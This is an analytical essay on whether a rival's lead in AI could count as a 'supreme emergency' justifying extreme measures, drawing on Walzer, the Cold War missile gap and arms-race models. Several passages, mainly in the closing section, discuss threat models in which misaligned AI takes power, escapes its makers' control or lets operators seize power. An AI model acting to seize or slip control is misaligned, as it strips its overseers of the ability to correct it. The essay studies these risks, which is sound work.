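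## Would a rival's lead in AI be grave enough and close enough?

For a Chinese lead in AI to create a supreme emergency, it would have to threaten something like the massacre or enslavement of a people, and the threat would have to be so close that the state facing it could not safely wait. People who warn of such a lead often skip the steps between the lead and the disaster. Amodei, for example, writes that it would put projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party in a position to dominate democracies militarily, perhaps with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep pace with China, but he borrows a term from competitive debating and calls this argument an "incomplete link chain". To complete it, someone would have to answer five questions:

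1. Which capability does the rival lead in? The country with the best model for mathematics may not have the best drones.
2. How large is the gap? A better weapon decides little if the other side can still counter it.
3. How long does the gap last? The next release may close it.
4. How does the rival turn it into military power? Somebody has to build the drones and train the units that use them.
5. What does the rival do with that power?

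A chain of five steps like this can be unlikely to hold even if each step looks likely. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, and an intelligence explosion would make several of the steps more likely at once.

Gravity depends above all on the last question. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank study of how China might respond to American superintelligence, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered". That could mean that the Communist Party loses power entirely, or only that China stops being a great power. Neither is grave enough by Walzer's standard. Britain lost its empire and its place among the leading powers in the twentieth century, and the British are still a free people. To meet the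 standard, Americans who fear coming second would have to fear something much worse than Britain's decline.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 to mean a lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing usually use other terms, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority". That is a weaker claim, since the United States has had robust military superiority over Mexico for more than a century and Mexico is still independent.

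The stronger claim depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A short lead could then matter a great deal. METR estimates that AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can handle, double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long. If AI improved itself so fast that the doubling time fell to two weeks, a six-month lead would amount to 13 doublings, or tasks more than 8,000 times as long. Task length doesn't measure military power, but the calculation shows how a lead that matters little in 2026 could become decisive later.

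Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could then disarm a nuclear power. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines millions of mouse-sized drones entering enemy territory to find and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, while robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a less advanced military, before anyone has built a new weapon. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between sole possession of superintelligence and the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the Spaniards were also helped by tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic.

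Aschenbrenner's prediction about dictatorship is probably his best argument that a rival's lead would be grave enough. He expects obedient machines to replace soldiers and police, and AI systems to assess every citizen for disloyalty with nearly perfect lie detection. Primoratz did not count enslavement as a moral disaster, partly because an enslaved people can still hope for freedom. If Aschenbrenner is right, this hope would be gone. Permanent rule of this kind would be much closer to the destruction of a people than Soviet rule over Eastern Europe was.

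But he makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that China's rulers could make their power at home permanent, which would be terrible for Chinese people but would not threaten another country's survival. The second is that they would impose the same system abroad, for which he cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. These are good reasons to fear for people whom Beijing regards as its own subjects, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule the United States.

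### The case against a decisive advantage

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed one. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States still cannot safely invade it, because North Korea could destroy cities in return. A country that AI had made enormously rich would face the same problem unless it could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the enemy launched.

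Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so an AI system's estimate of its chances would be hard to trust. The threatened state could also take countermeasures, such as these:

- It could build decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could move missile submarines to a lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go.
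- If the enemy had a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon accepts that some of these measures would themselves be dangerous. He also concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat his argument, and that if only one side could disable its enemy's communications, this could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it supports Aschenbrenner's prediction no more than it supports Fearon's.

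A more practical weakness in Fearon's case is that moving submarines and rebuilding command systems takes years, and a government that did not see the danger coming might not have started. His argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, or with an ally prepared to use them. Vietnam has neither, and China invaded it in 1979. If gravity were the only test, Vietnam would have a better claim to an emergency than the United States.

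LawAI, a research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins. Supporters of racing can accept the second point and still say that the threat would be worse if China won. But they cannot assume that the winner will rule the world without explaining how it would overcome the loser's nuclear deterrent.

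A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive, and suggest that the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where only the fifth level would stop the most determined operations by a powerful state. A country that fell behind could therefore steal the leader's model. Aschenbrenner fears that China will steal American models, but the United States could reduce a Chinese lead in the same way. If Chinese companies kept publishing their best models, American companies wouldn't need to steal them.

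Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. More chips allow more AI researchers and more experiments to run at once. They also make a stolen model more useful. If China built the better model and the United States stole it, the United States could run many more copies than China could.

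Industry and organisation also limit what a lead in AI can achieve. Fearon points out that an AI system might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, agree on designs and learn to fight with it. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives a recent example from the American war against Iran. AI helped American forces strike more than 2,000 targets in four days, but it also helped them use up weapons that will take many months to replace. It also gave them no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines.

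This limit would probably restrain China less than the United States. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. A country that builds so quickly might turn a small advantage in software into a large number of weapons.

Even a real monopoly does not determine what its owner will do. Ferguson compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not conquer the Soviet Union, which Ferguson attributes to self-restraint. Someone who fears China can reply that Stalin would have used a monopoly differently. That may well be true, but it is a claim about a particular government's intentions, which facts about the technology cannot establish.

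### How close is the danger?

The last chance to prevent a disaster may come years before the disaster itself. Suppose a rival began an intelligence explosion in March and would be unstoppable from May, although it could not attack anyone until the following year. Its neighbours would have to act by April. It is reasonable to apply Walzer's test of imminence to the last chance to act, since his concern about Britain in 1940 was whether it could safely wait. But a government that does this has to show when that chance will pass, which depends on how close the rival is to becoming unstoppable, how fast AI is improving and what the rival is trying to do.

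By most measures, China is behind the United States in AI. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months. He thinks it would be closer to 18 months without Chinese distillation of American models. Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

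Test scores, by contrast, suggest that the gap is narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October the figure was around 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Both trends can be real, because when the best models approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks even if one developer reached that level half a year earlier. The sources also have interests here, since Anthropic wants tighter controls on China and the Chinese state owns China Daily.

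Forecasts of very powerful AI are spread over decades. The 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but that forecast is now largely out of date. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it has already arrived. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. The speed of progress since then favours the earlier dates, but armies and economies could still take as long to adapt as Mueller assumed.

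A Chinese victory would be imminent only if AGI were close and China were trying to reach it first, and the public evidence that China is trying is thin. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a real race to involve much heavier government investment, less movement of researchers between countries and far fewer openly published models.

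China seems to put other goals ahead of building superintelligence. JPMorganChase finds that American strategy concentrates on the most advanced models, while China's puts more weight on using cheaper, "good enough" ones throughout the economy and selling them abroad. China's effort is also scattered, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. That variety may make China hard to beat commercially, but a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably concentrate its scarce chips.

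Some evidence suggests that China may want to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and they say only that China does not appear to be racing in public, which leaves open the possibility of a secret project. Beijing also resents attempts to hold it back. It dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown, which included keeping advanced chips from China, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But Beijing could object to the plan without wanting to reach superintelligence first, because the chips matter for everything else it wants to do with AI.

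Aschenbrenner expected China to mobilise once it understood what was at stake. If so, the United States has a reason to prepare. But a rival that has not yet started mobilising is like Walzer's example of a murderous regime too weak to attack for a generation, though the wait could be much shorter. American officials have also not always acted as if time was running out. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

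### Three possible leads

If China's best models were six months ahead of America's on benchmarks, the threat would not be grave enough to count as a supreme emergency. The United States has held about the same lead over China, and the Chinese people have not faced massacre or enslavement as a result. Chhabra is right that six to nine months of better hacking tools matter to national security, but so do better submarines, which do not by themselves create a supreme emergency. Officials would need to identify a particular capability behind the scores and show that it worked outside the tests, that the United States could not counter it in time, and that China could use it to destroy or subjugate the country. They would have to do this before they could judge how close the disaster was.

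A lasting edge in cyberattack would be more serious. The United States has recently held a temporary one. Anthropic's Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. Ferguson stresses that an attacker needs only one such flaw, while defenders must find and fix them all. Even so, Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. For a rival's edge to last, its AI would have to keep finding flaws faster than everyone else's AI could repair them.

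A rival with such an edge could do great harm. An attack that shut down power, water and hospitals for a few days would kill some people, and one that lasted all winter might kill millions. But Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack on nuclear command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a missile strike or overthrow the government. Showing that the threat is grave enough would therefore require evidence that the country could not restore its vital systems, or that the attack would leave it open to conquest.

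The test of imminence would still be a problem, because a rival that is able to attack may not be about to. Russia has been able to destroy American cities for decades. Walzer regarded such a standing threat as a supreme emergency, but the only response he accepted was a threat to retaliate. By analogy, a rival's lasting cyber advantage might justify threatening something terrible in return. To justify more than a threat, a government would need signs of an actual attack, such as intruders planting destructive code in the power grid while the rival's army mobilised.

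The third case, a hostile regime whose AI is rapidly improving itself, is the most likely to pass both tests. The regime's lead could grow every week, and a government that waited until the regime had new weapons might act too late. If the regime had also announced that it meant to wipe out a neighbouring people, the neighbour's position would be at least as bad as Britain's in 1940.

Officials would still need good evidence that the improvement was fast and would continue, because it might slow down when the regime ran short of chips. They would need to know that the regime could turn its new knowledge into weapons before others caught up. They would also need evidence of what the regime intended, since hostility can range from trade sanctions to genocide. And the regime would have to remain in control of the AI, because otherwise the danger would come from the system itself rather than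 from a rival's victory.

China does not fit this description at the end of 2026. The clearest measurements of AI speeding up its own development come from Anthropic, an American company. If China began to show the same acceleration, with comparable computing power and a secret state project, the case that the threat was imminent would be much stronger, but its gravity would still depend on what China's leaders wanted.

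### Can a small chance of an immense harm be enough?

Some officials might grant that a Chinese conquest is unlikely but argue that the harm would be so immense that even a small chance of it is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "it's game over" if America does not win in AI. Walzer called the bombing of German cities a wager, but that offers this argument little support, because Germany had just conquered most of its neighbours and the evil in question was far from remote.

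If a small chance of disaster could replace imminence, this argument would permit the United States to destroy foreign cities to avert a danger that had a 99.9 per cent chance of never happening. A one in 1,000 chance that all 340 million Americans would die amounts to 340,000 deaths on average, more than Walzer's estimate of the deaths from the British bombing of Germany. The same reasoning would have permitted the United States to attack the Soviet Union with atomic bombs in 1948, in case the Soviets later started a nuclear war. It would also permit any government to bomb a foreign laboratory that studied dangerous viruses, and China to bomb American data centres.

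The argument can also support opposite policies. If a small chance of Chinese domination justifies an all-out race, then a small chance that racing will kill everyone justifies stopping it by force. Fearon makes a similar point about what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics allows, the threats are endless and there is no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

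Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that it would be foolish to ignore the risks of advanced AI even if worries about them are probably unfounded. They are right about precautions that violate no one's rights. A government can fund better locks on its laboratories or research into AI safety because of a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, just as a family insures its house against fire. But the family may not demolish the neighbours' house to make a firebreak unless there is actually a fire.

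A more careful official might say that by the time the evidence is good, it will be too late to act. This is sometimes true, and it could be true of an intelligence explosion. But people can say the same about any danger, including an imaginary one, so the official needs some evidence that the last chance to act is about to pass. How much evidence is needed should depend on what the government wants to do. A one in ten chance of conquest within a year might justify seizing a company's chips and paying for them later, but it would not justify an AI program with the same chance of killing everyone in Bolivia.

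## Who judges that the danger is real, and how good have such judgements been?

The people who declare an emergency often stand to gain power or money from it, and much of their evidence is secret. Walzer tells leaders to study the case and guard against self-interest, but the public also needs a way to check whether they have.

### How an issue becomes a threat to survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe what they call securitization. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something people value is in danger of destruction. The threatened thing is often the state, but it could be an economy or a religious community. The speaker then asks an audience, such as the public, legislators or other officials, to support emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in *Racism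 and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, E-International Relations). Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim.

How seriously people take a threat does not always depend on how many people it kills. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments deal with road deaths through ordinary politics, but since September 2001 they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. A defender of these measures could reply that terrorists might obtain much worse weapons, whereas road deaths are fairly predictable.

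Walzer asks whether a danger is grave and close, while securitization theorists ask how people came to believe that it is. An audience can accept a false claim or reject a true one, so showing that someone has securitized an issue does not show that the danger is unreal. Some critics of the theory want governments to securitize climate change because they think it deserves an emergency response.

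### Who promotes the idea of an AI race?

A 2026 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues describes technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the US-China AI race. One of the co-authors summarises much of it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators investigating a data scandal that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

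Washington has been receptive to arguments that invoke China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that people there can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that the comparison with the Cold War is largely driven by securitization, the framing of an issue as a security threat.

Companies have used the race to argue for policies they want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes several of their submissions to the government on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that the outcome of a global competition would depend on policy. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Scale AI won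 a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. At least one official grew suspicious and later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

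Most of what the companies have gained, such as contracts and lighter regulation, is what successful lobbying usually wins, and governments can grant it without breaking any rule. The securitization of AI is incomplete because Washington has accepted much of the language of survival but few measures that only an emergency could justify.

A warning can be right even if the person giving it stands to profit, and someone with no stake in it can check it. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. Their commercial interests also differ. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology.

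People who want to slow down face the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals for a slower pace would all benefit Anthropic, although he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. If a financial interest were enough to refute a warning, we would have to dismiss Amodei's fears about unsafe AI along with Altman's about China.

### The missile gap

American officials have misjudged a rival's lead in a new technology before. Between 1957 and 1961, many of them believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* includes a CIA history of this "missile gap" and a chapter on it by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

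The mistake began with an overestimate of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of a new long-range type, the Bison. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and the official forecast soon rose to 500 within four or five years. CIA economists found the error by studying photographs of the planes' tail numbers, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

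The agencies were still arguing about bombers when the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had essentially kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Even most of the CIA's sceptics assumed that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to cripple the United States.

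By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting. An investigation found no evidence for this. Lanphier also pointed out that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so the count of six tests and the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 could not both be right. Convair stood to gain from fears of a large Soviet program, but the contradiction was real, and CIA officials slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

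Their next estimate, in February 1960, was still far too high. The table compares its forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, predicting only 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took these figures seriously, partly because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money and would benefit if the threat looked small.

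Better evidence ended the dispute. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that the missile gap was a hoax. That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, confirmed that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

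Meanwhile the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programs for long-range nuclear attack. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, was ahead by 1961 at the latest, and had 1,054 by 1967. The false alarm helped the Air Force argue for a larger force and became a prominent issue in the 1960 presidential election, although the United States would have built many missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates.

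The officials who feared a missile gap were right that Soviet ICBMs could destroy American cities, but wrong about how many there were and how soon there would be more. In Walzer's terms, they judged the gravity of the danger fairly well but badly misjudged its imminence. People who warn of a Chinese lead in AI could make the same mistake even if they are right about what superintelligence could do.

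### Can courts check the claim?

Judges have often deferred to the armed forces on whether an emergency exists. In 1942 the US Army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast on the grounds that spies and saboteurs might be among them. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to leave. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, accepting the military's claim that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal.

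Justice Robert Jackson dissented in Korematsu v. United States (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld a military order excluding Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. He thought judges were badly placed to assess military necessity and so should not endorse the order. A military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, he wrote, but a court that approves one creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. If a court approved an illegal AI program because officials said China was close to superintelligence, later governments could cite the precedent to justify illegal programs against other rivals.

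Korematsu's conviction stood for four decades. A federal judge threw it out in 1983, after researchers discovered that government lawyers had withheld reports contradicting the Army's claims.

### When officials dismiss a real threat

Governments also underestimate threats. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Kaplan writes that Keith Brewer, who headed US naval intelligence, refused for many years to believe it. Brewer had worked on the American bomb and could not accept that any other country had the skill to build one. An American AI researcher who is proud of a difficult breakthrough might underestimate a Chinese laboratory in the same way.

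Failing to recognise a real danger can cost many lives. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons. It therefore explained away the troops massing on Israel's borders and ignored several warnings. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had called up most of its reserves, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

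Correcting for overestimates of a threat can also lead to underestimates. After the missile gap, American analysts became more cautious about Soviet numbers. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the Soviets to have 600 to 700 launchers by fiscal year 1968, more than the 514 to 582 in the latest official estimate. By 1970 the Soviets had more launchers than the United States. Officials who remember only the missile gap may therefore be too slow to believe the next warning.

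### Secrecy and outside checks

Secrecy prolonged belief in the missile gap. President Eisenhower had learned how the bomber forecast went wrong, and he knew what the U-2 had photographed, but he did not tell Congress about the flights. Symington and his allies heard mainly the Air Force's figures, so they thought that officials who denied the gap must be dishonest or foolish. Secrecy also misled experts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, who stopped receiving the joint estimates in 1959. They tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles and thought this was cautious, unaware that some agencies expected 50.

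Secrecy can also hide a real danger, because an analyst who finds worrying evidence may not be allowed to show it to the one expert who would understand it.

Both problems are likely to be worse with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show whether its computers are training a superintelligence or running a shopping website. Companies also hold much of the best evidence about AI progress, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

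Consulting outside experts helps only if the evidence they are given is good. In August 1959 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, consulted a panel of military officers and industry specialists. A year earlier its members had predicted that the Soviets would carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by mid-1959, but there had been only 25. They correctly concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash program. But they thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, when the true number was probably below 100.

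The panel's prediction was useful because the tests could prove it wrong. Officials who say that China is racing to superintelligence could make their claim testable too by writing down what they expect to see within six months, such as the Chinese government moving scarce chips into a single project. They should also say what would change their minds. Reviewers with security clearances, including members of Congress from both parties, could then compare the predictions with the evidence. They would need to see every agency's figures and any dissents. One team could look for signs that officials were exaggerating the threat, and another for signs that they were missing something.

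The reviewers would also have to be independent of the companies. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks do with government supervisors. Karpf objects that bank supervision works because the law requires it. He expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to apply eventually for much better-paid jobs there, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. His objection to self-regulation would be weaker if Congress required the access and the government paid the evaluators well.

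Supporters of racing may reply that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for a review. That is a reason to choose the reviewers and give them clearances now. The review itself could then be short, since Dulles's panel met for only three days.

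## Does the argument defeat itself if racing makes catastrophe more likely?

Even if independent reviewers confirmed that a hostile China was close to superintelligence, an all-out race could be the wrong response, because racing brings dangers of its own. If racing adds more danger than it removes, it makes disaster more likely, and the need to avoid disaster becomes a reason not to race.

### The assumptions behind the race

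In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself in this way. They accept its two main assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that these assumptions together imply three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win the race.

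The first danger is war, since a rival that expected to lose everything might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too big. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

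The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they point out that a system able to defeat every great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers. They also think a decisive advantage is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up. At that speed, researchers would have little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on its successor.

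The third danger is that the United States might keep control of superintelligence but lose its democracy. The few people who ran the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would also have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Designing such limits takes time and public debate, which a secret race doesn't allow.

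Katzke and Futerman are most convincing about how bad a loss of control would be. Anyone who says superintelligence could disarm China has to accept that it would be extremely dangerous if nobody controlled it. They are less convincing about how likely a loss of control is, because a powerful system need not be hard to control, and AI that improves quickly might also speed up safety research. Their argument also does not apply to people who want only a modest military edge, but losing a modest edge would not be a supreme emergency.

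Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of three dangers: losing the race, war and loss of control. Losing is a danger because a race has at most one winner. If American racing provoked China into joining a race it had not been running, the United States might become more likely to face a Chinese superintelligence.

They also describe how a race could lead to accidental war. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its missiles. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so both sides might overestimate their own strength. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

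### Which assumptions are in dispute?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing and dispute two of them. They doubt that AGI would provide a decisive advantage, and they deny that any rival is certain to race. They do not contest that AGI may be feasible soon, or that a nation's security would depend on who gained such an advantage.

An intelligence explosion could give the leading state a decisive advantage by letting it pull far ahead in weeks. But that state would have no advantage if it lost control of its AI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue is more likely when progress is so rapid.

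They also argue that racing would be very dangerous even if all four assumptions were true. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- People misuse AI that obeys them.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI.
- A series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
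- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each behave as intended.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these dangers. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be a catastrophe. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which governments cannot speed up as easily as software development.

Supporters of racing can reply that alignment researchers need advanced AI to study, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to have the problems that matter. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

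Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a warning from these tests is useful only if the developer can respond by stopping. A government that has decided it cannot stop therefore gains little from them.

### Is racing always the better choice?

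Many supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with scores of 3 each if neither side races and 2 each if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then lower the score for a race between both sides from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because it may not bring a decisive advantage. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

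Even after these changes, racing never scores worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race either way. They also note that extinction may be much worse than these scores suggest.

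Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma instead, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They score racing alone so low because they think it would still risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy.

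### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can lead teams to neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

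A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

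*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

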